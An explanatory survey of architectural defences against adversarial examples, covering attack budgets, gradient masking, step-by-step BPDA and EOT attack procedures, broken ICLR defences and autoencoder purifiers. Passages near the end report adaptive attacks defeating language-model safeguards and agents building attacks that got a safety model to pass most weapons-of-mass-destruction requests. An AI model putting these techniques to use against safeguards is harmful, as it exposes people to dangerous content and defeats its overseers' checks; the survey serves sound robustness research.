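# Architectural defences against adversarial attacks: autoencoders, sparsity, masking and special layers

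## Adversarial examples and what counts as an architectural defence

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within some stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or forbidden output. In the standard case, the attacker shifts the colour values in a photograph by amounts nobody would notice, and an image classifier that recognised a car now labels it a dog. Serban, Poll and Visser recount in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) that attackers were fooling linear spam filters with small edits by 2004. The term "adversarial example" dates from about ten years later, when Szegedy and colleagues found that very small changes can mislead a deep network. An architectural defence tries to resist such attacks by changing the network's structure, for instance by adding a component that cleans the input or by using layers that react less to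 small changes.

Critics could long reasonably ask who would use adversarial attacks outside a laboratory, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) gave one answer. The researchers used a standard attack to alter images so that they misled publicly available vision models. The same images then misled commercial systems whose weights the researchers had never seen, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make a system misidentify a person or overlook sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

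### Budgets, attackers and accuracies

A classifier f computes a score for every class and returns the label with the highest score. To define an adversarial example one has to fix a clean input x₀, a way of measuring distance (a norm) and a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, then call x an adversarial example if

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ f(x₀).

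Older definitions of an adversarial example are based on the smallest change to an input that changes the predicted label. Setting a limit on the size of the change in advance is more useful for judging defences, because every defence is then tested against an attacker with the same limit.

Three norms are common. The ℓ₀ norm is the number of values changed, the ℓ₂ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Much of the research on images uses ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, which allows every red, green and blue value to change at once, each by up to about 3% of its range. This limit is an imperfect stand-in for "looks the same to a person". A picture rotated by a few degrees looks much the same, yet it may lie far outside the limit. Serban and colleagues count the choice of metric among the field's open questions.

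A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be scores for every class or just the label. Zhang and colleagues had black-box access to the commercial systems and white-box access to the public models they used as substitutes. This was enough to attack the commercial systems because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another.

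Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define robust accuracy as the probability that the model classifies an input correctly and gives the same answer everywhere within distance ε of it. Nobody can compute this probability exactly for a network of realistic size, because deciding whether a single input meets this condition is already NP-complete for ordinary networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero).

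Researchers therefore bound a model's true robust accuracy from above and below. For the upper bound, they run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly, since a better attack might break more of them. In published results, "robust accuracy" nearly always means this measured figure, so it means little without the name of the attack. The lower bound is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any successful perturbation within the budget. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that certified accuracy can never exceed the measured figure.

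The upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from proofs sometimes nearly meet. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same attacks, includes one small network that classifies 32.64% of images correctly under attack, and proofs cover 32.24%. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. A proof of this kind shows only that the predicted label doesn't change. Brau and colleagues stress that a model can be confidently wrong about an input and still have a valid certificate for it.

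### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier shows how a change of 3% can do so much damage. Let the score be w·x + b, with one class for positive scores and another for negative ones. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, and the score moves by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Each product is largest when δᵢ uses the whole budget and takes the sign of wᵢ, so the largest possible shift is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

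CIFAR-10, the usual test set for this research, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. If every weight has size 0.01, then ‖w‖₁ is 30.72, and with ε = 8/255 the attacker can move the score by about 0.96. Each value contributes at most about 0.0003, but the total is large because all 3,072 contributions move the score in the same direction.

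Random noise of the same size has almost no effect here. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is ε‖w‖₂, or about 0.017, which is about 55 times smaller than the adversarial shift. A model can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still be easy to attack. Brau and colleagues observe that adversarial perturbations are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance.

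Deep networks are not linear, but a linear approximation often works well enough near a given input, with the gradient of the score replacing w. The formula suggests where a designer might intervene. Cleaning the input is meant to shrink δ before it reaches the weights. Sparsity and masking remove terms from the sum, bounded layers limit the size of the sum, and random layers leave the attacker unsure which w will be used. Any of these defences may still fail against an attacker who knows about it.

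### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the method for attacking a linear classifier to a deep network. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss (the quantity that training reduces) with respect to the input once, then moves every input value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is the best possible attack on a linear classifier, but a single large step may fail on a deep network because the gradient changes as the input moves.

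Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. After each step, the attacker clips the result back into the budget if it falls outside, then recomputes the gradient. The number in a name such as PGD-20 is the number of steps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports results under PGD-20 and PGD-100 with a step size of ε/10.

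The choice of step count and step size can make a test weak, whether by accident or on purpose. AutoAttack removes most of that freedom by bundling four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) lists the four attacks as two variants of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size; a targeted version of FAB, which looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary; and Square, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. Square needs no gradients and is included partly to catch gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker while adversarial examples still exist. In that paper's experiments, FAB and Square broke nothing that APGD had not already broken, which its authors take as consistent with no masking.

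AutoAttack is a sensible minimum test, but its four attacks are not tailored to any particular new layer, and a defence can withstand them all for reasons unrelated to robustness.

### Adversarial training as the baseline

The most widely used defence leaves the architecture alone. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Written out, one looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over training pairs (x, y), of

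max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where L is the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the idea with FGSM supplying the perturbations, and Madry and colleagues later put PGD in its place. Neither attack solves the inner maximum exactly, so training minimises something smaller than the true worst-case loss. For that reason, Brau and colleagues note, adversarial training comes with no guarantee, and one can only test the result with the attacks one has.

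It works nonetheless. The table lists some CIFAR-10 entries from RobustBench as of 2 April 2026, for ℓ∞ and ε = 8/255. The last column gives each entry's lowest robust accuracy from any evaluation known to the maintainers.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
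| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Bartoldson's network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Bartoldson and colleagues rank first, at 73.71%. The maintainers rank MeanSparse second, which adds operations to a trained network to flatten small variations in its activations. Its AutoAttack score is higher, at 75.28%, but a modified APGD lowered that to 73.10%. The modification, BPDA, runs the real defence forwards but uses a smooth substitute for it when computing gradients. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls the MeanSparse network the most robust model, based on the 75.28% score.

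Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher figure, 74.97% under AutoAttack, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Their model is an adversarially trained vision transformer, a network built on attention instead of convolution. They measured this themselves, and the April leaderboard does not include the model. Only part of the gain can be credited to the transformer. With 2,000 passes through the training data, their smaller model reached 71.31%, against 70.69% for Wang and colleagues' convolutional network. The rest of the gain came from a larger model and 10,000 passes.

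Most of the gap between 44% and 74% seems to have a similar explanation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Anyone who credits a structural change with a few points of robustness has to show that the gain did not come from more data or longer training.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by more than the top leaderboard entries suggest. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the same leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The robust models had a mean clean accuracy of 87.49%, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.50%. Part of that gap reflects older or smaller architectures. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design, the robust models lost 7.59 points on average, and the 41 models with an exact match lost 7.92. Architectural defences are appealing because a structural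 change that preserved clean accuracy and avoided the extra computation of adversarial training would be valuable.

### Where the boundary runs

An architectural defence changes which operations a system performs on an input at test time, not only the learned weights those operations use. A defence that changes only the weights, by training on different data or with a different loss, is not architectural. This excludes adversarial training, even though a network with new weights computes a different function. Pruning a network is architectural because it removes some of the connections, so the computation has fewer weights.

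Serban and colleagues classify defences differently. They separate "guards", which stand in front of the model, from defences "by design", and their architectural class includes custom training penalties and defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another. Under the blank-page test, distillation is a training method because it leaves the form of the deployed network unchanged.

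A detector is not an architectural defence either. It flags and discards suspicious inputs but does not change the classifier's answer to any input that gets through. This may be enough when the system can refuse to answer, but a car's vision system can hardly do that on the road. Serban and colleagues add that attackers can aim adversarial examples at the detector too.

Some defences change only the network's output scores. The module that Fu and colleagues propose scrambles the scores that a black-box attacker relies on but never changes the winning label. Every adversarial example of the original network therefore remains one, but is harder to find by querying. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the module has no effect on attackers who use only labels. An earlier scheme of this type kept 61.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, under a standard attack. When Fu and colleagues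 let the attacker alternate between lowering and raising the observed loss, accuracy fell to 41.5%.

A purifier placed in front of a frozen classifier counts as an architectural defence because it changes the function the system computes. If p is the purifier and f the classifier, the system returns f(p(x)) instead of f(x). Serban and colleagues would call the purifier a guard. Fu and colleagues would call it an external plug-and-play module, a category they keep separate from changes to a model's internal structure.

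Whether preprocessing counts as part of the system determines what the attacker gets to see. Serban and colleagues include any preprocessing in the system under attack when they define white-box and black-box access. An experimenter who computes adversarial examples for the model f alone and then feeds them through the preprocessing p has tested the defence against an attacker who does not know about it.

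In the linear example, suppose p replaces each pair of neighbouring values with their average. Where the two weights in a pair have the same sign, the attacker pushes both values the same way, so the average moves just as far and the purifier doesn't weaken the attack. If all pairs are like that, the maximum shift is still 0.96. Where the weights are +0.01 and −0.01, the pair no longer affects the score. The attacker can't use that pair, but the classifier also loses whatever it had learned from the contrast between the two values. To do better, a purifier has to remove what the attacker added while keeping the information the classifier uses.

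The other awkward case is a layer that works only if the network around it is adversarially trained. The layer is architectural because it changes the network's form, but the robustness comes from the combination. The fair way to measure the layer's contribution is to train the same network in the same way on the same data without the layer, and subtract its robustness from that of the full network. The paper on activation amplification and attenuation makes a comparison of this sort and reports that its plug-in module raised the robustness of an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, by 4.99% on a combined measure over several attacks.

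The difference in accuracy between a network with a defence and the same network without it is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. MeanSparse adds 1.57 points to Bartoldson's network under AutoAttack, but subtracts 0.61 on the best known figures. The gain also becomes a small loss on CIFAR-100, a harder test set with a hundred classes. RobustBench lists MeanSparse there at 44.78% under AutoAttack but at 42.25% when the attacker uses BPDA, slightly below the underlying network's 42.67%.

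## Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

The flattening in MeanSparse may explain why it lost its lead when the attacker switched to BPDA. Where a function is flat, its gradient is zero, so it can't guide PGD or most of the attacks in AutoAttack to an adversarial example, even one close by. An attacker who knows about the flattening can use BPDA to compute gradients as if it were absent.

An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defence under test. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) add that the attacker should move last, building the attack after the defender has fixed every detail. The attacker may use everything known about the defence and is limited only by the stated budget and access. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker gets another turn. The three researchers also reject limits on the attacker's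 computing time, because a defence is no more robust merely for taking ten seconds to attack instead of one.

### How gradients become useless

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains that a masked gradient may be tiny, very noisy or misdirected. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking inevitable, as opposed to networks that acquire it in training, and describe three kinds.

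Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. They usually come from an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, but numerical instability can also cause them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that ended by computing log(exp(y)). This is mathematically equal to y, but computing it made the gradients unstable, and the defence broke once the attackers removed this step.

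Stochastic gradients come from defences that draw random numbers at test time. A gradient computed for one draw is correct for that draw, but the deployed system will draw again, and the same attack step may then have no effect.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times, as some purifiers do. The chain rule multiplies one factor per pass. If each factor is about 0.5, fifty passes shrink the gradient to roughly 10⁻¹⁵ of its size, and if each is about 2, it grows by a factor of roughly 10¹⁵. Athalye and colleagues avoid this with a change of variable. They write the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged, and search over z.

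### A rounding layer, worked through

The linear classifier from the previous section had 3,072 input values between 0 and 1 and weights of size 0.01. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker could move its score by 0.96. Suppose the defender adds a layer r that rounds each value to the nearest 0.1, so the score becomes w·r(x) + b.

The derivative of the score with respect to xᵢ is wᵢr′(xᵢ). The function r is a staircase, flat everywhere except at 0.05, 0.15 and so on, where it jumps, so its derivative is zero at almost every input. FGSM and PGD move each value by the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the image stays where it started. Even after a thousand steps of PGD, the measured robust accuracy would be close to the clean accuracy.

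With BPDA, the attacker keeps the rounding when computing the score but pretends that r is the identity when computing the gradient, which then comes out as w. Take an image with a score of +0.5. To lower the score, the attacker moves every value by 0.031 against the sign of its weight. A value of 0.53 pushed up to 0.561 now rounds to 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the classifier receives a change of 0.1, more than three times the budget. A value of 0.50 pushed up to 0.531 still rounds to 0.5 and contributes nothing. If the values are spread evenly, about 31% of them are close enough to a jump to cross it, and the total shift is about

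3,072 × 0.314 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96.

The attacker could achieve the same without rounding. The score ends near −0.46 and the label flips. No other perturbation within the budget does better, because raising an input value never lowers its rounded value. The layer removes the gradient but does not reduce the vulnerability.

Rounding can sometimes help. If r had only the two levels 0 and 1, and every value in the image were already close to one of them, the attack could not push any value across the jump at 0.5, so it would fail. But PGD fails whether or not rounding helps, so a defender could not use it to tell which is the case.

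Goodfellow used a staircase of the same type against CLEVER, a score that uses gradients at random points near an input to estimate how large a perturbation a model can withstand. With 255 steps per unit, the staircase only rounds the input to 8-bit precision, but all the sampled gradients are zero, so even a very fragile model gets a high CLEVER score. Replacing each jump with a steep ramp makes the function continuous, but if the ramp covers a fraction δ of each step, a random point still has zero gradient with probability 1 − δ.

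### BPDA and EOT step by step

BPDA applies to a network containing a layer L with no useful derivative.

1. Choose a differentiable function g whose outputs are close to those of L. If L cleans an image, its output should resemble its input, and the identity often works.
2. Run the defended network forwards with L in place and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient backwards through the network, using the derivative of g when the calculation reaches L.
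4. Take a PGD step, clip the result to the budget, and return to step 2.

BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so it often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. Using g in the forward pass as well as the backward pass means attacking a different network from the one deployed. Athalye and colleagues found this many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

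EOT (Expectation over Transformation) applies to a network whose output depends on a random draw.

1. At the current image, make n independent draws of the defence's randomness.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss under each draw.
3. Average the n gradients.
4. Take a PGD step along the average, clip it, and return to step 1 with fresh draws.

The procedure works because the gradient of an expected value equals the expected value of the gradient: ∇E[f_r(x)] = E[∇f_r(x)], where r is the random draw. The number of draws can be small. Athalye and colleagues found ten enough against stochastic activation pruning, which switches off activations at random.

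The averaging has to happen within each step of the attack, as results for the defence ME-Net show. ME-Net discards a random share of an image's pixels and rebuilds the image from the rest. The original evaluation used BPDA and restarted the attack many times to account for the randomness. Tramèr and colleagues repeated that attack and measured 35% accuracy. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random masks at every step, accuracy fell to 15%. For a version of ME-Net with adversarial training, it fell from 50% to 32%, which is lower than the 40% or more that the same network keeps with adversarial training alone.

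### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues developed BPDA while examining the defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Of the nine that claimed white-box robustness without offering a proof, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Under attack, six of these kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh, a purifier tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up, though one had claimed only about 15% accuracy at half the usual budget.

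One of the seven defences resized and padded each image at random. The paper proposing it reported 32.8% accuracy under an attack over a small fixed set of random patterns, and described an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% with expectation over transformation (EOT).

Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, is the most instructive of the nine because they did test it with an attack of their own design. The encoding replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The idea came from the view that networks are fragile because they behave almost linearly, and the zeros and ones break that linearity.

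Thermometer encoding turns inputs into binary values, which ordinary gradient descent can't handle, so Buckman and colleagues wrote LS-PGA, an attack that searches over the encoded values. A network with thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack at ε = 0.031. When they also used LS-PGA for adversarial training, accuracy rose to 80%, far above any result known at the time.

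Their own results suggested that something was wrong. Adversarial examples computed on a different, adversarially trained network reduced the accuracy of theirs to 67%. These examples were made without access to their network, yet they lowered its accuracy more than attacks with full access did.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, replacing each switch on the backward pass with a ramp that starts at k/10 and rises with the colour value. (They write that rounding the ramp down gives back the switch, but that would give a row of zeros, so they presumably meant rounding up.) Without adversarial training, the encoded network fell to 1% accuracy at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, no better than an ordinary network. With adversarial training, it fell from 80% to 30%, while the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues kept 47% without the encoding. The encoding had made adversarial training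 worse because a network learns to resist the examples it trains on, and LS-PGA had supplied weak ones.

### Thirteen defences whose authors had tried adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then selected thirteen recent defences from the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reported results for all thirteen. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, wrote down why the original tests might have been too weak, and revised their attack until it worked.

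All thirteen defences were weaker than claimed, and most were no more robust than an undefended model. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the team behind each defence. One team never replied, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. None of the attacks needed a new technique. Many of the teams had tested their defence by reusing an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it to their own.

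The thirteen defences failed in different ways, which is the argument for tailoring each attack. The original evaluation of ME-Net left the defence's randomness in the gradient. For k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in a layer, the gradient was valid over too small a region to be useful. Another defence, asymmetrical adversarial training, had good gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks.

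That defence gives every class its own detector, and one version predicts the class with the highest detector score. The attack in the original paper raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do this by raising all the scores equally, including the correct one, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the others, which reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. BPDA and EOT would not have helped, because the gradients were accurate and the original attack was maximising the wrong quantity.

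Tramèr and colleagues list six recurring themes in their attacks, such as including all preprocessing in the attack or correcting the loss function. The most common theme applies to only seven of the thirteen defences. They conclude that no single strategy would have been enough and that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They don't dismiss the underlying ideas, however. When they removed ME-Net's preprocessing and attacked the bare classifier, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, so training on masked and rebuilt images had apparently made it slightly robust.

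### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because the gradients are masked. Each sign comes from a comparison that has a predictable result when the attack works properly.

| Sign | What it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack is getting stuck | If the iterative attack wins, masking may still be weakening both |
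| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The gradients are misleading, since a white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack | If the black-box attack loses, it may simply be weak |
| An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some inputs | The attack is faulty, since it could swap in an image of another class | How robust the defence is at the real budget |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients missed | The gradient attack overlooked easy targets | If sampling finds none, there may still be many |
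| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The attack cannot use the extra room | A rising success rate may still be far below the best possible |

The signs of gradient masking can expose a bad test much more reliably than they can show that a test is good. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points. SPSA did worse than PGD on all but one of the models, which the paper takes as confirmation that those models have no gradient masking. The check was worth running because it exposed the remaining model. But SPSA used only 16 or 32 samples to estimate a gradient with 784 components, so it could do worse than PGD even if PGD were doing badly. Transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples made for another network, have a similar weakness. According to Tramèr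 and colleagues, even the best of them usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

A positive sign can also mislead about the cause. One of the thirteen defences classified digits by generating candidate images for each class. In its original evaluation, attacks at ε = 0.5 failed to bring accuracy to zero. At that budget an attacker can turn every pixel mid-grey, which makes all the images identical, so the attack must have been faulty. Tramèr and colleagues then tried random perturbations, which brought accuracy below 50% after a few thousand trials per image. This result fit the fourth sign, but the random search succeeded because the defence's scores varied so much between runs that repeated trials eventually produced a wrong answer by chance.

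Many researchers now routinely run BPDA and EOT together. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports such a test on three datasets. The combined attack was the strongest on two of them, but slightly weaker than plain PGD on the third, even though it used more information about the defence. Approximate gradients are sometimes inaccurate, so Athalye and colleagues recommend combining several attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does. If two attacks each break a different 30% of the images, robust accuracy appears to be 70% under either attack alone, but is at most 40% when both are counted.

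*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature on robustness testing, finds no single procedure for checking for gradient masking that works across deterministic, random, multimodal and agent-based systems. It also cites work that traces inflated results for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, to masking caused by certain training settings, so masking can occur even when the architecture is unchanged.

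### "It survived our attacks, so it is robust"

Most papers that propose a defence rely on an argument like this one:

1. The authors attacked the defence, knowing how it works and staying within the budget.
2. The defence still classified 60% of the test inputs correctly.
3. If any of those inputs had an adversarial example within the budget, the attacks would have found it.
4. Therefore the defence's robust accuracy is 60%.

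The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise was often false in 2017 and is now usually true, at least in the sense that authors try to satisfy it. The second is rarely in doubt, and Athalye and colleagues reproduced the claimed 80% for thermometer encoding exactly. The argument depends most on the third, which papers seldom state. It was false for thermometer encoding because the attack could not get useful gradients, for ME-Net because the attack did not average over the randomness, and for asymmetrical adversarial training because the attack had the wrong goal.

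A defender can reasonably claim that the attacks would probably have found an adversarial example if one existed, but this claim is only as strong as the attacks tried. Tramèr and colleagues face the same problem with their own figure of 37%, which someone might yet lower. They argue that this is unlikely because both the defence and the attack are simple, and because more steps and restarts lower the figure by only one further point. They accept that their case remains empirical.

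Some unproven defences are more doubtful than others. The third premise is unproven for adversarial training too, but Athalye and colleagues tried to break the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues in 2018 and left it with 47% accuracy. Eight years later, its RobustBench entry stands at 44.04%. By contrast, thermometer encoding lost 50 percentage points of accuracy to its first serious outside attacker.

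The same argument has also failed in other areas of research. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences meant to stop language models from obeying forbidden requests or instructions planted in the text they read. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds the same error in research on attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. Researchers changed the gradients that these attacks depend on but kept testing with fixed attacks, and when those attacks failed, they wrongly concluded that the data was private.

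Some designers still disturb gradients on purpose. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence against attackers who can see only a model's output scores, and reports that it withstands EOT and one other adaptive attack. The paper notes that averaging, which EOT relies on, removes random variation in the scores but not a fixed bias. Withstanding EOT is therefore weak evidence of robustness when the distortion is fixed, and the claim then depends mainly on the result against the other attack.

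### Automating the attacker

If every defence needs its own attack, the number of experts limits how many defences can be checked. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can write these attacks. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to write a program that turns the images into adversarial examples against that defence. The benchmark combines 51 implementations of published defences with 24 that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises. As an ensemble, the strongest agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30% respectively.

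The benchmark counts a defence as broken when its accuracy falls below half the clean accuracy. The unbroken 63% are not necessarily robust, because many agents failed before they could test robustness. In the preprint by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), the best agent on real code got 31 of the 51 defences to run properly, made 22 differentiable and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow software library, largely because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. Agents that got as far as attacking a defence with obfuscated gradients never found a way around the obfuscation. One agent wrote its own substitute gradient for a non-differentiable operation, as BPDA requires, but the substitute just added up the pixel values and gave the attack no useful direction.

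Agents have since become better at designing attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started from a library of more than 30 published attacks on language models and developed new ones. Against a safety model released by OpenAI, the best new attack succeeded on up to 80% of requests about weapons of mass destruction, compared with under 50% for existing methods. These results are compatible with what Tramèr and colleagues found about the thirteen defences, because an agent that reads the code and revises its attack is not following a fixed recipe. But their broader claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks now looks too strong.

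## Autoencoders that clean the input

The averaging purifier in the linear example followed a fixed rule and removed useful contrasts along with the attacker's changes. An autoencoder instead learns from data which parts of an input to keep. It is a neural network trained to reproduce its own input, usually after passing it through a narrow middle layer. As a defence, it sits in front of the classifier.

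### Encoder, bottleneck and decoder

*Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression* (Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal, 2021) describes the usual design. An encoder p compresses an input of n values into a code of k values, with k smaller than n, and a decoder q expands the code back to n values. The layer that holds the code is called the bottleneck. It is too small to represent every possible input, so the autoencoder has to learn to use it only for patterns that recur in the training data. The decoder's output should therefore leave out a perturbation that matches none of those patterns.

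An ordinary autoencoder learns by copying clean inputs. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input x and has to produce the clean original x̄. Training lowers the mean squared error

(1/n) Σᵢ (x̄ᵢ − q(p(x))ᵢ)².

The corruption may be random noise or perturbations from known attacks. The training data also includes clean inputs, so that the network learns to leave them unchanged.

In most designs the rebuilt image goes to an unmodified classifier f, and the system returns f(q(p(x))), so a defender can protect a classifier that is already in use. Mahfuz and colleagues also try dropping the decoder and giving the code directly to the classifier, which means retraining at least its first layer. They say that each of their defences fails on its own against a white-box attacker who adapts to it, and they recommend keeping several and hiding which one is in use.

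### The argument for purification

The case for putting an autoencoder in front of a classifier goes roughly like this:

1. Natural inputs lie on or near a thin region of input space, the data manifold, and adversarial examples lie off it.
2. The autoencoder moves an adversarial example back to the point on the manifold where the attacker started, or close to it.
3. The classifier is right about points on the manifold.
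4. Therefore the classifier and autoencoder together are right about adversarial examples.

Adversarial examples do not always lie off the data manifold. *Fortified Networks* (Lamb, Binas and colleagues, 2018) cites a study by Gilmer and colleagues in which the classes are two hollow spheres, one inside the other. The manifold in that study is known exactly, and adversarial examples exist on it. An autoencoder that only returns inputs to the manifold would leave these examples unchanged.

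Some theory supports the second premise. For an ideal denoising autoencoder r trained with Gaussian noise of variance σ², (r(x) − x)/σ² approaches the gradient of log p(x) as σ shrinks, where p(x) is the probability density of the data. So the autoencoder moves its input towards more probable ones. Lamb and colleagues note that this may fail far from the manifold, because training rarely samples such points. Even near the manifold, the more probable image need not be the original. A handwritten 4 that an attacker has pushed most of the way to a 9 may well have a 9 as its nearest probable neighbour.

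Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked APE-GAN, a purifier trained to turn adversarial examples into images that a second network can't tell from clean ones. APE-GAN moved their adversarial examples further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8.

The third premise is the most plausible, since classifiers are usually accurate on natural test images. But here the classifier receives reconstructions of those images, which differ slightly from the originals, so it loses some accuracy even without an attacker.

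A more basic objection is that f(q(p(x))) is itself a feed-forward network, so an attacker can compute its gradient with the chain rule and search for inputs that fool the autoencoder and classifier together. The premises would then have to hold for every perturbation within the budget, but most of the evidence for them comes from perturbations aimed at the classifier alone.

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) trained an autoencoder to map adversarial examples back to the originals, using MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The autoencoder removed at least 90% of the errors, even when the adversarial examples came from a different classifier. One classifier's error rate fell from 99.9% to 2.3%, close to its 1.8% on clean digits.

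Then they attacked the autoencoder and classifier together. The attack succeeded with less distortion than it had needed against the classifier alone:

| Classifier | Average distortion, classifier alone | With autoencoder in front |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Classifier built on an autoencoder | 0.098 | 0.043 |
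| Convolutional network | 0.095 | 0.038 |

The purifier made all four systems easier to attack. Gu and Rigazio suggest that an autoencoder trained with no knowledge of the classification task has more blind spots for that task. This seems right, and it is a problem for any purifier that learns only to rebuild images, because a reconstruction error that is small in squared distance can still lie in the direction the classifier is most sensitive to.

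### A linear autoencoder in two dimensions

A small example shows when a purifier can help. Suppose an input has two values, x₁ and x₂, and the classifier's score is x₁ + 3x₂, positive for one class and negative for the other. An ℓ∞ attacker, who can change each value by up to ε, can move the score by up to 4ε. Now suppose the input first passes through a linear autoencoder whose encoder keeps only x₁ and whose decoder returns (x₁, 0). The score becomes x₁, and the attacker can move it by only ε.

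If all natural inputs lie exactly on the first axis, the autoencoder improves robustness. An attacker moves the clean input (t, 0) to (t + δ₁, δ₂), and the autoencoder returns (t + δ₁, 0). It removes the off-manifold part of the attack but leaves the part along the manifold. The smallest budget that can flip the label rises from t/4 to t.

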